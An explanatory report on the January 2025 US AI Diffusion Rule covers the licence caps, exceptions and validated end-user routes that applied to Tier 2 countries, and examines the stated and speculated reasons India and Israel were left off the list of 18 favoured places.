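# India's and Israel's Objections to Tier 2 Placement under the January 2025 US AI Chip Export Rule

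## US chip export controls before 2025 and the standing of India and Israel

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which regulated exports of advanced computer chips. The rule would have given 18 countries and economies nearly free access to the chips used to build artificial intelligence, continued to bar about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, and limited exports to everyone else. India and Israel were in the limited group, soon informally called Tier 2. Both had close defence ties with the United States and had until then been able to import the same chips without a licence. The objections that followed came more from industry and the press than from formal protest by either government. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would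 withdraw the rule.

### Chips, licences and total processing performance

The chips at issue are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on a screen, which requires many simple calculations at once, as does training an AI model. Training involves feeding data through the model and repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers (the "weights") that determine its output. Nearly all of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and the largest models take tens of thousands of GPUs wired together in a data centre. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. Officials and journalists usually count in units of its H100, which came out in 2022.

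An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for most goods with both civil and military uses. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) notes. Licence requirements vary in strictness with the policy officials use to review applications. Officials grant a licence under a "presumption of approval" unless they find a reason not to, while applicants can expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial". BIS also writes licence exceptions, which let an exporter ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

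These rules apply even to chips that never enter the United States. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, but BIS claims jurisdiction over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. An Indian or Israeli data-centre operator that orders H100s is therefore buying a product subject to US export controls, wherever it ships from.

BIS decides which chips need a licence partly by their total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so the result is the same. When the results differ, the highest one counts, according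 to a guide to the rules by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. TPP can also be added up across chips, so BIS can use it to limit a whole shipment or a whole country. The White House estimated that one such limit in the 2025 rule, 26.9 million TPP, equals roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. That is about 15,800 TPP per GPU, the same as an H100.

### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022, when it began requiring exporters to get a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of BIS's later Diffusion Rule, recounts the agency's reasoning that China could use the chips to modernise its armed forces, improve calculations for designing weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run mass surveillance.

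Two gaps in the 2022 rule appeared within a year, the first of them technical. The rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia legally avoided it by designing versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection-speed test. It required a licence for data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and for those with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their TPP per square millimetre was high enough. The H100, at 15,800, is far above both TPP thresholds. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining large numbers of weaker modern chips, without also restricting old or consumer models.

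The other gap was that a Chinese company could buy chips through a third country or a foreign subsidiary. BIS wanted to stop this diversion, so its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. CSET observed that, among these countries, researchers in Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Pakistan most often wrote AI papers with Chinese colleagues.

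For most of the newly covered countries, the licence requirement served more to screen buyers than to block sales. CSET gave the example of a French cloud company that wants H100s for its Saudi subsidiary, which would need a licence and would probably get one. A Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese firm Alibaba would probably be refused one. BIS did not cap the total number of chips a country could buy.

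Under the 2023 rule, an exporter also needed a licence to sell chips to a buyer in any country, including India and Israel, if it knew the chips were going to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in China or another arms-embargoed country. This requirement outlasted the Diffusion Rule, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports BIS's guidance that it still applies.

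### Where India and Israel stood

The October 2023 licence requirement covered countries in BIS's country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless they were also in A:5 or A:6. BIS uses these groups across all its export rules. The D groups list countries of concern, with D:1 covering national security, D:4 missile technology and D:5 US arms embargoes. The A groups list countries in good standing. Groups A:1 to A:4 correspond to the four multilateral export control regimes, while A:5 and A:6 list friendly countries, with those in A:5 receiving more favourable treatment.

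The licence requirement applied to neither India nor Israel. India was in A:5 and in no D group, so it didn't need the exemption. CSET lists Israel in both D:4 and A:6, and Israel was exempt only because of its A:6 entry. ArentFox Schiff's *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May* identifies Israel and Cyprus as the only countries in both groups. From late 2023 until the Diffusion Rule, an Indian or Israeli company without a parent in an embargoed country could therefore buy any number of H100s without a US licence. Both countries also had little use for the scheme that BIS opened in October 2024 to approve trusted data centres in advance, since it was for places where a licence was necessary.

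India had gained its position in stages. An earlier BIS rule removed India from groups D:2, D:3 and D:4, and nine Indian organisations from the Entity List, which names foreign bodies subject to special US export restrictions. In June 2016 the Obama administration recognised India as a "Major Defense Partner", a title created for India. India then joined three of the four export control regimes in under two years (it remains outside the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group). In August 2018 BIS moved India from A:6 to A:5, making it the group's 37th member. BIS's *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018) presents the move as fitting for a Major Defense Partner and explains that countries in favoured groups generally need fewer licences and can use more exceptions.

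In 2023 the two governments added an Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), which included AI. Just Security's *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits of U.S.-India Tech Cooperation* traces multi-billion-dollar joint projects to it, including India's purchase and local assembly of American drones. The same article questions the value of the 2016 title, because the US had promised only to "work toward" sharing technology with India as it does with its closest allies, and neither side ever defined its obligations under the partnership. India is not a treaty ally and has not sought to be one.

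Israel's ties with the US are older than India's and, in military terms, much deeper. Washington made Israel a "major non-NATO ally" in the 1980s and in 2016 pledged it $38 billion in military aid over ten years. Ally status brings privileges in arms purchases and joint research but no promise of defence, and the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. Israel's standing under US export controls was weaker than India's. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the official table of country groups, lists Israel as a member of none of the four regimes and places it in three of the five D groups. Israel was free to buy chips in 2023 only because it was also listed in group A:6.

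### The announcement of 13 January 2025

The Diffusion Rule removed the basis on which India and Israel had been able to buy the most powerful chips without a licence. For these chips, BIS replaced the list of D groups, and the exemption for A:5 and A:6, with the word "worldwide". Every export of an H100 now needed a licence or a licence exception, whatever the destination. BIS kept the old list and exemption for the weaker class of controlled chips, so India and Israel lost nothing there. For the most powerful chips, a country's position now depended on which exception it could use, and BIS drew up a new and much shorter list for that purpose.

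The 18 favoured places were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Commentators called this group Tier 1. Companies based there could keep buying without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips on or rent them out for purposes the rule forbade. The existing near-ban continued for Tier 3, which consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, including China and Russia. All other countries were in Tier 2. Buyers there could place small orders without a licence, but larger orders needed one and counted towards a national cap, unless the buyer was approved as a trusted data-centre operator.

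The table compares the export controls that would have applied to a large order of H100s in five countries before and after the January 2025 rule. In each case, the buyer has no trusted status and no parent company in an embargoed country.

| Destination | BIS groups | From November 2023 | Under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A:5 | No licence | No licence, after certification |
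| India | A:5 | No licence | Licence, up to a national cap |
| Israel | A:6 and D:4 | No licence | Licence, up to a national cap |
| Saudi Arabia | D:4 | Licence, usually granted | Licence, up to a national cap |
| China | D:5 | Licence, usually refused | Licence, usually refused |

Saudi Arabia already needed licences, and the new rule capped them. India and Israel lost their exemption and became subject to the cap on the same day, which put them level with countries that BIS had been watching for diversion since 2023. That probably explains much of the surprise in New Delhi and Jerusalem. Many other countries also lost the top rank. Group A:5 had 37 members after India joined, and the rule had only 18 favoured places, so at least 19 members dropped out.

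Counts of the countries in Tier 2 vary. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number at about 120, while other counts in the press ran as high as 170. BIS gave no list and defined Tier 2 only as the countries in neither of the other two groups, so the total depends on which countries are excluded. Subtracting the United States, the 17 favoured countries that are UN members (Taiwan is not) and all the arms-embargoed countries from the UN's 193 members leaves about 150. Subtracting only the best-known adversaries, such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, instead of all the embargoed countries leaves about 170. Leaving out the countries that already needed licences under the 2023 rule gives about 130, which is nearer the low figure, though whether anyone reached 120 that way is a guess.

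The rule took effect on the day of its announcement, but exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, 120 days after BIS published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 January. Shipments already on their way by 15 May could arrive under the old rules until 16 June, and a few security requirements for data centres would not apply until January 2026. However, BIS intended to count chips against the caps from 13 January. It also invited public comments until 15 May, so governments and companies that disliked their placement had four months to press a new administration to change it.

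## What the January 2025 rule let a Tier 2 country buy

The Diffusion Rule's most often quoted limit, 50,000 chips for each Tier 2 country, applied to only one of the ways a buyer in India or Israel could have obtained H100s. Small orders, purchases by approved data-centre operators and chips for engineering work did not count towards it, so a country's total could have gone well past 50,000. The table lists the routes open to a buyer with no parent company in an embargoed country. The H100 figures come from dividing the TPP limits by about 15,800.

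| Route | Who could use it | Ceiling | In H100s | Counted against the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | No |
| Ordinary licence | Any buyer | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Ordinary licence after a government agreement | Any buyer | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country, 2025–2027 | 100,000 | Yes |
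| National VEU status | Approved data-centre operators, including Indian and Israeli ones | Rising to 5.06 billion TPP per company in each country | 320,000 | No |
| Universal VEU status | Approved operators based in the US or Tier 1 | 7% of the firm's AI computing power in one Tier 2 country | Depends on the firm | No |
| Chip development and production | Private companies | None | No limit | No |

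### Small orders

BIS considered the small-order limit for each calendar year to be well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. The agency's threshold for such a model was 10²⁶ training operations. Harithas (2025) puts GPT-4 at about a tenth of that in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a report for the Washington think tank CSIS. A rough calculation supports the agency's view, since 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need between four and five years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

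A university in Haifa or Chennai could buy 1,000 H100s without any official approving the sale. At 15,800 TPP each, the chips would total 15.8 million TPP, or 59% of the yearly allowance. The university would certify that the purchase kept it within the limit. The exporter would notify BIS before shipping, as required for any shipment above 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s), and submit the certificate within 30 days of the shipment. The university could buy about 700 more H100s that year and another 1,700 the next.

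According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the overwhelming majority of chip orders were this small. The exception had conditions that could restrict ordinary buyers. Exporters had to sell directly to the final owner, which excluded the distributors through whom many institutions buy hardware. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), defines the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity" that owns the chips, so a conglomerate's ten subsidiaries would have had to share one allowance. It is unclear from that definition whether public universities owned by the same state would also have had to share one.

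### Licences under the country cap

For a larger purchase, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Officials would presume approval until the chips licensed for a country reached 790 million TPP, and follow a "policy of denial" after that. BIS required a purchase order or equivalent contract with each application, though the parties could make the deal conditional on getting the licence. A licence would generally last one year and cover only the quantity ordered, which made it hard for a company to reserve part of the cap for chips it might want later. BIS did not set aside shares for particular buyers, so the first large applicants could have used up most of a country's allowance. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

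An Indian data-centre operator that ordered 16,000 H100s would have needed about 253 million TPP, more than nine times the small-order limit and 32% of India's cap. Two more orders of that size would have left India room for only about 2,000 more H100s until the end of 2027. A German company placing the same order would have faced only extra paperwork, because 253 million TPP was the level at which BIS wanted a copy of a Tier 1 buyer's certificate.

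The cap was the same for every Tier 2 country, and the National Law Review predicted that giving India and the Solomon Islands equal allocations would be a compliance nightmare. A cap of 50,000 H100s would have allowed one chip for every 28,000 people in India, which has a population of about 1.4 billion, and one for every 200 in Israel, which has about 10 million.

Only chips that BIS licensed from 2025 onwards counted towards the cap, so the H100s that Indian and Israeli companies already owned did not. Powerful graphics cards that manufacturers neither designed nor marketed for data centres did not count either, because a separate exception covered them. The cap also excluded chips below the control threshold. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the example of Nvidia's H20, a weaker relative of the H100. If a licensed chip failed or its owner sold it abroad, BIS would subtract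 it from the total.

The cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, was a single total for 2025 to 2027. A country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for any new allocation. The cap is commonly misread as annual, perhaps partly because one sentence in the explanatory part of BIS's document describes adding up the chips licensed "in a given calendar year". Under the binding text, BIS would count cumulatively from 2025, and the allocation was not "newly available" each year. Harithas and Rhodium Group both read it this way.

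For any order too large for the small-order exception, the exporter had to apply for a licence and wait, even if India or Israel had used none of its cap. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, can give the impression that chips within the cap needed no licence, because its passage on Tier 2 describes exports "without a license" up to a capped amount. That description is true only of the small-order exception, and the note's table of licensing policies correctly shows that larger orders needed a licence.

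### Doubling the cap by agreement

A Tier 2 government could raise its country's cap to up to double, or 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s), by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips. The White House described these as arrangements to align with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The US departments of State and Commerce would lead the talks. A company could also prompt talks by asking for more than the cap in its licence application and naming the officials in its own government whom BIS should contact.

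BIS created a list for countries that had given such assurances but published it empty, so no country had a larger cap on the first day. Even if India or Israel had negotiated a larger cap, it would have stayed in Tier 2, with a licence requirement and a ceiling. Rhodium Group found no procedure in the rule for moving a country up to Tier 1. BIS could have added a country to the 18 in Tier 1 by amending its regulations, but it set no conditions for a government to meet.

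### What the cap meant in newer chips

By January 2025 Nvidia was already replacing the H100 with faster chips, and the limits allowed fewer of them. Harithas converted the limits using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which imply a TPP of about 36,000 for the newer B200. Dividing the cap of 790 million by 36,000 gives roughly 22,000 chips. For the still faster GB300, Harithas calculated about 13,200. The small-order allowance of 1,700 H100s a year was equivalent to about 740 B200s, and the Indian operator's 16,000 H100s would have used the same share of the cap as about 7,000 B200s.

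The cap allowed the same computing power throughout, since 22,000 B200s have about the same TPP as 50,000 H100s. Harithas describes it as shrinking, which is right for the number of chips. A capped country's position relative to everyone else's would have worsened. Harithas cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years, so American and Tier 1 companies could have bought much more computing power in 2027 with the same number of chips, while India's and Israel's totals each stayed at 790 million TPP. BIS gave no figure for the years after 2027 and planned to review the allocations annually.

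### Approved data-centre operators

The Diffusion Rule split the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) existing scheme for approving data centres into two kinds of validated end user (VEU) status. Both mattered to India and Israel because an approved operator no longer needed a licence for each order, and its chips did not count against the country cap. BIS's question-and-answer page, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gives the example of an imaginary company, ABC. While ABC has no VEU status, its licensed chips count towards the total of the country where they are installed. Once it becomes a national VEU, it has its own allowance.

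An Indian or Israeli operator could apply for national status. Once approved, it could have up to 633 million TPP installed in the first quarter of 2025, or about 40,000 H100s. The limit rose by roughly 20,000 H100s a quarter for a year and then by 50,000 a quarter, to 5.06 billion TPP, or about 320,000 H100s, from January 2027. BIS set these amounts to keep each operator about 12 months behind the computing cluster needed for the most advanced model. By the end of 2025, one approved company could have held as much computing power as all the ordinary licence holders combined in a country with a doubled cap.

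The 320,000 limit applied to each company in each country, though published accounts disagree on whether it was per company or per country. BIS headed the column "per-company per-country allocation" and added that several national VEUs could operate in the same country, each with the full amount. Gibson Dunn and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* interpret the limit the same way. Three approved operators in India could therefore have installed a total of 960,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 allowed under the cap. An Indian company that also wanted a data centre in Israel would have needed a second approval, which would have come with its own allowance.

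Getting approval would have been much harder than these numbers suggest. Applicants had to:

- protect their data centres to a standard that the US government uses for sensitive cloud services, with a yearly outside audit;
- show that they no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from China;
- report their chip holdings twice a year and, unless the law prevented it, hand over a list of customers;
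- explain how they could prove that the chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, adds that companies had to give assurances that the chips would not be used to violate human rights, for example through large-scale surveillance. It sees the separate allowance as an incentive for foreign firms to adopt American standards. Harithas expected the condition on Chinese equipment to be costly because many countries had built cheap Chinese networking hardware into their infrastructure.

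The rule is also unclear about whether an Indian or Israeli company could have qualified without an agreement between its government and Washington. In the section on applications, BIS wrote that such assurances "may be sought" before it granted national status. In the detailed guidelines, however, it made companies from Tier 2 eligible only "if there is a government-to-government arrangement". On the stricter reading, no company in either country could have used the most generous route open to local firms until its government had signed an arrangement with Washington, and BIS could have revoked the company's status if either government later withdrew.

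Companies based in the United States or another Tier 1 country could apply for universal status, a single approval that covered data centres in every country outside Tier 3. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the US and other Tier 1 countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. The percentages applied to everything owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. A cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have installed up to 250,000 across all Tier 2 countries. That total could have included up to 70,000 in India and another 70,000 in Israel, each more than the standard country cap.

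Renting from American cloud companies might have been enough for a customer in Bengaluru or Tel Aviv who only wanted computing power. Harithas thought India somewhat protected because these companies were behind much of its planned capacity. Renting was a poor option for a government that wanted sovereign AI compute, or for a local company that wanted to compete with the American firms. BIS aimed to decide on complete applications for universal status within 30 days and ruled out conditions beyond its published guidelines. It set no such target for national applicants and could add requirements depending on the country.

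Harithas expected this difference to matter a great deal because data-centre projects rely on borrowed money. An operator waiting for approval would have had to repay loans on a building with no chips in it. Many owners would probably have leased the space to an American company that already had universal status. Brookings objected that Washington would create artificial scarcity and choose a few American companies to distribute the chips. It also found no indication of which companies and countries regulators would favour for national status. Both criticisms fit the text of the rule, but BIS withdrew it before anyone could see how officials would handle applications.

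### Designing and making chips

India and Israel both have many chip engineers, and Nvidia employs designers in Israel. Engineers developing a new chip need samples for testing, often alongside large numbers of existing chips. BIS wrote License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) for this kind of work. It let a private company outside Tier 3 receive controlled chips, and the related software and technical know-how, without a licence or any limit on TPP. The company had to use them to develop, produce or store such chips, and the finished products had to be for customers outside Tier 3.

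Shipments under this exception did not count against the country cap. The company had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update them at least every six months. BIS intended the exception to limit damage to supply chains. The exception would have let an Israeli design centre or an Indian testing laboratory continue most of its work.

The exception had two important limits for these countries. Companies wholly owned or controlled by a government were ineligible, which excluded state-owned chip ventures, and nobody could use the exception to train an AI model. A design centre that also did AI research on its own cluster would have had to import the chips for that research by another route, even if the same engineers used both sets of chips.

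### Subsidiaries in Tier 1 countries

An Indian or Israeli company could not avoid the restrictions by opening a subsidiary in Germany. The licence exception for Tier 1 applied to buyers located in the favoured countries, but excluded any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent elsewhere. An Indian company's subsidiary in Munich therefore needed a licence to order 16,000 H100s, while a German company there could place the same order with a certificate. The subsidiary could use the small-order exception, but because BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent, it would have drawn on the same 26.9 million TPP allowance as the head office in India.

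The rule is less clear about how officials would have treated the licence application. In the text in AGORA, the Munich subsidiary falls under two consecutive clauses: one presumes approval for exports to any Tier 1 country, with no cap, and the next applies the policy for capped countries to any company headquartered in Tier 2. The first clause seems more likely to have applied, because the Bureau of Industry and Security said on its website that licensed chips would count against the host country's allocation, and Germany had no allocation. The company would still have had to apply and wait, unlike its German competitors.

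### Renting computing power and exporting models

BIS restricted where companies could ship chips far more than who could use them remotely. A start-up in India could rent H100s in Ireland or Virginia, run existing models on them and train most new ones, and none of this would have counted against India's cap. The agency said it was placing no new restrictions on people who use even the most advanced models online.

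The main exception was training a model that took 10²⁶ operations or more. Tier 1 buyers had to certify that they would not rent out chips for this purpose to companies based outside Tier 1 unless BIS authorised it. VEUs had to accept the same condition, and they also could not train such a model in a Tier 2 country for their own use. They could adapt an existing one if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training.

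Chips bought under the country cap would have been enough for such a project. If all 50,000 H100s worked on one model at 40% of their peak speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months. A single buyer was unlikely to obtain them all, and BIS could attach conditions to the licences. Still, the cap alone probably would not have kept a determined country from training a model of that size, especially in 2026 or 2027.

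BIS also controlled the export of model weights in that case. Exporting the weights of a model at or above the threshold required a licence, and officials would presume denial for recipients based in Tier 2. American and other Tier 1 companies could store such weights in their own data centres in India or Israel if they met strict security standards. The control did not apply to weights published for anyone to download, or to unpublished models less capable than the best published one. In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model above the threshold.

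The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US rules, which in practice meant nearly all advanced chips. An Indian company that trained a model of this size in India would have needed US permission to send the unpublished weights to a customer in another country, or even to another Indian company. It could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. Harithas warned that this gave Tier 2 developers a reason to move to open models, where Chinese companies were already strong.

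## Why India and Israel were left off the list of 18

When BIS published the list of 18, it gave two general criteria for inclusion but did not explain how any particular country met or failed them. Officials said little more in public. Most of the reasons given for capping India and Israel come from analysts and journalists, and several are guesses.

### The official criteria

In the rule, BIS described the places on the list as ones whose governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology. Each place also had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests that the United States shares with its allies and partners.

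Six pages later BIS repeated the list and the criteria. It left the diversion criterion almost unchanged, but now required the ecosystem to encourage uses of AI with "significant economic benefits" and no longer mentioned shared security interests. India and Israel both have large technology industries, so they would seem to pass the economic version easily. The earlier version requires a political judgement about whether their firms would serve American security interests. BIS did not say which version it had applied.

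The White House summarized the criteria more briefly as "robust technology protection regimes" and technology ecosystems aligned with US interests. Nobody published a scoring method or a minimum standard. *Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, an economist's article in The Secretariat, called the criteria for the tiers poorly defined. *Computational Resource Control*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, found the methods behind the country allocations ambiguous.

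The officials responsible for the rule spoke about it only in general terms. The BIS press release quotes four of them, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan, and none mentions India or Israel. Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and "closely allied countries". He stressed smuggling and the incentive for partners to use trusted vendors when he spoke to reporters (Fortune, 2025).

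Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, spoke at CSIS the day after the announcement. In the transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he said the chip controls were meant to keep American technology out of Chinese military AI. He also complained that BIS's budget had been almost flat since 2010 and that its staff still searched licensing records by hand. An agency in that position depends heavily on other governments to catch smugglers. That may be why BIS put so much weight on those governments' controls, although Estevez raised these problems to ask for money, not to explain the list.

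The nearest thing to an official explanation is a second-hand account from Gregory Allen, who directed CSIS's AI centre, in CSIS's podcast *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) on the day the rule came out. Government officials had told Allen that a favoured country had to be more than a close ally. It also needed a history of trusted cooperation on sensitive technologies and a record of limiting smuggling. Allen then gave Turkey (as a source of smuggling to Russia), Singapore (as a source of smuggling to China) and Israel as examples of countries that fell short. He did not attribute these examples to the officials.

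### India, Russia and the Shreya shipments

Seth interviewed three analysts for *Why did US exclude India from unrestricted access to AI chips?*, published by Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, said that India's relationship with Russia "puts it outside a super safe category". Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentioned recent reports that a few Indian companies had helped Russia's war in Ukraine. Jones also described a perception that India controls technology less firmly than some of the 18 listed countries do.

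Richard Rossow, who works on India at CSIS, was more optimistic. The rule offered some countries a way to exceed the standard cap, and Rossow imagined India would be on the short list for it. Neither Rossow nor Jones thought the Indian government would have been surprised by the rule. Sullivan had been in New Delhi the week before, and Jones assumed he had told Indian officials what was coming.

India's friendship with Moscow cannot by itself explain the change in 2025. It goes back to the Soviet period, yet BIS promoted India to group A:5 in 2018 and left it out of the 2023 chip controls. The 2025 rule made a licence requirement the worldwide default, and BIS made its broadest exception only for what it called "particularly low-risk destinations". India could therefore lose its old position without having done anything new.

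Recent reports of diversion by an Indian company had also alarmed the Americans, according to the economist Ajay Shah in *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected*. The company had supposedly bought 1,100 Nvidia chips in Malaysia and sold them on to Russia for $300 million. The original Bloomberg report of 27 October 2024, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Indian pharm co exports Dell Technologies servers to Russia despite intl restrictions* (2024), counted servers, not chips. Bloomberg used data from two trade-tracking firms to show that Shreya Life Sciences, a Mumbai drugmaker, had exported 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers to two Russian trading companies between April and August 2024. The 998 servers for which specifications were available contained H100s.

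The mistake makes the case look much smaller than it was. Each PowerEdge XE9680 server has room for eight GPUs, so the 998 servers could have held about 8,000 H100s. The price is also consistent with eight GPUs per server. At $300 million for 1,111 units, each cost about $270,000, which is plausible for a machine with eight H100s at the $25,000 each that Shah quotes, but far too much for one chip. Eight thousand H100s come to about 126 million TPP, nearly five times the yearly small-order limit and 16% of India's cap.

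Kryzhnyi's (2024) summary of the Bloomberg report, *Russia finds way to buy sanctioned Nvidia AI chips*, identifies Malaysia as the main source of the equipment and India as an important intermediary. Tom's Hardware's *Indian firms secretly funneled AMD, Nvidia AI GPUs to Russia* adds that the trade began in September 2022 and that the shipments were legal in India. The United States and the European Union restricted sales of these servers to Russia, but India had not adopted their restrictions. The case is therefore directly relevant to the diversion criterion, which concerned what a government had done to stop such trade.

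American officials certainly knew about Shreya. On 30 October 2024, three days after Bloomberg's story, the US Treasury sanctioned the company along with other Indian firms it accused of supplying Russia. It is less clear whether the case affected India's place in the rule. The White House said it had consulted companies, members of Congress and foreign governments for ten months before the announcement, so work on the rule began before the shipments Bloomberg counted. Officials could still have settled the list of 18 late in that period. Shah cites no source for the American alarm and does not say that it determined India's tier.

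### Israel and the unfinished technology agreement

*Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*, published in the Israeli business newspaper Globes on 12 February 2025, gives the most detailed account of Israel's placement. It traces the placement to an unsigned agreement on "trusted technology", meant to prevent leakage to China, which Washington had been requesting since 2021. When Yair Lapid was prime minister, the two countries began work on a deal to share AI and quantum computing technology. They signed a memorandum promising to manage the risks together, including data security in research, export restrictions and the monitoring of investment. Lapid's government fell before they could sign the agreement itself, and Benjamin Netanyahu's government did not make it a priority. By February 2025, officials from Israel's Finance Ministry were holding talks on the necessary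 arrangements.

The subjects of the memorandum suggest where Washington saw weaknesses. A joint university project can pass know-how to a Chinese partner, and a Chinese investor can gain access to a start-up's designs, but neither would move chips such as the H100 out of Israel. Of the subjects that Globes lists, only export restrictions deal directly with the diversion of chips. Research security and investment screening fit better with BIS's other criterion, an ecosystem that serves common security interests.

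Globes reports the memorandum and the talks as facts, but it introduces the link to Israel's tier with "it is believed" and doesn't say who believed it. The Finance Ministry's talks make the link more plausible, because Israeli officials were evidently working on the same gap within a month of the announcement. But the talks are evidence of what Israel expected the Trump administration to want in February, and they don't establish what the Biden administration had in mind when it drew up the list.

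Allen gave a different reason, a history of "a lot of smuggling kind of activity" through Israeli territory. He named no goods, companies or dates. A published case involving India gives the number of servers and names the buyers, but no comparable evidence supports Allen's remark about Israel. The remark deserves some weight because Allen had been talking to officials about the rule, but it could also have been a personal impression.

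Some accounts also mention NSO and Candiru, two Israeli spyware makers that BIS put on its Entity List in November 2021. BIS accused them of supplying foreign governments that used the software against journalists, activists and officials. Globes took the bureau's role in both matters as a sign that national security was involved in the chip dispute. It does not claim that the listing caused Israel's placement, and there is good reason to doubt that it did. The two companies sold Israeli products to foreign governments, which is a different problem from American chips leaking to China. BIS also exempted Israel from the chip controls in October 2023, almost two years after listing the two companies.

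### Comparison with other capped and favoured countries

A country had to meet both criteria to get onto the list, so BIS could have capped India for one reason and Poland for another. Any explanation must also meet a harder test, that all 18 favoured places had what India or Israel supposedly lacked. The table compares seven places on four measures that might have mattered. "Regimes" refers to the four export control regimes, and "coalition" refers to the 38 partners that joined the United States in restricting exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

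| Place | Under the rule | Defence treaty with the US | Regimes joined | BIS's earlier friendly group | In the coalition on Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Capped | No | 3 | A:5 | No |
| Israel | Capped | No | 0 | A:6 | No |
| Singapore | Capped | No | 0 | A:6 | No |
| Switzerland | Capped | No | 4 | A:5 | Yes |
| Poland | Capped | Yes | 4 | A:5 | Yes |
| Ireland | Favoured | No | 4 | A:5 | Yes |
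| Taiwan | Favoured | No | 0 | A:6 | Yes |

Alliance with the United States does not explain the list, although Sullivan referred to closely allied countries. BIS favoured Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States. It capped 19 of the other 31 NATO members, including Poland and the Baltic states, which CNAS's *Trump Should Support European AI Allies* (2025) recommended as strong partners. Membership of the export control regimes does not explain the list either, since Taiwan belongs to none of the four, while Switzerland, which BIS capped, belongs to all of them. BIS also did not simply follow its own earlier ranking, which had placed Taiwan in the same friendly group as Israel, one step below India.

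Membership in the coalition on Russia explains the list better. All 18 countries on the list belonged to it, while India, Israel, Singapore and Turkey did not. This explanation fits what Chakravorti and Jones said about India, and it might account for Israel's placement without reference to smuggling. However, no official gave membership as a reason. Estevez spoke proudly of the coalition in the CSIS interview but did not connect it to the list. Another 20 members were also left off, so membership was at most necessary for inclusion.

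Globes suggested that the Western countries left off the list, among them Austria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Greece, Hungary and Switzerland, shared with Israel a lack of laws against leakage to China and Russia. This is hard to accept for the EU members because they apply the same EU regulation on exports of sensitive technology as Germany and France, which are on the list. Poland had also been screening some foreign investments since 2015, whereas Ireland's first general screening law took effect on 6 January 2025, a week before BIS announced the list with Ireland on it. Some of the excluded countries may enforce their laws poorly, but Globes gives no evidence of that.

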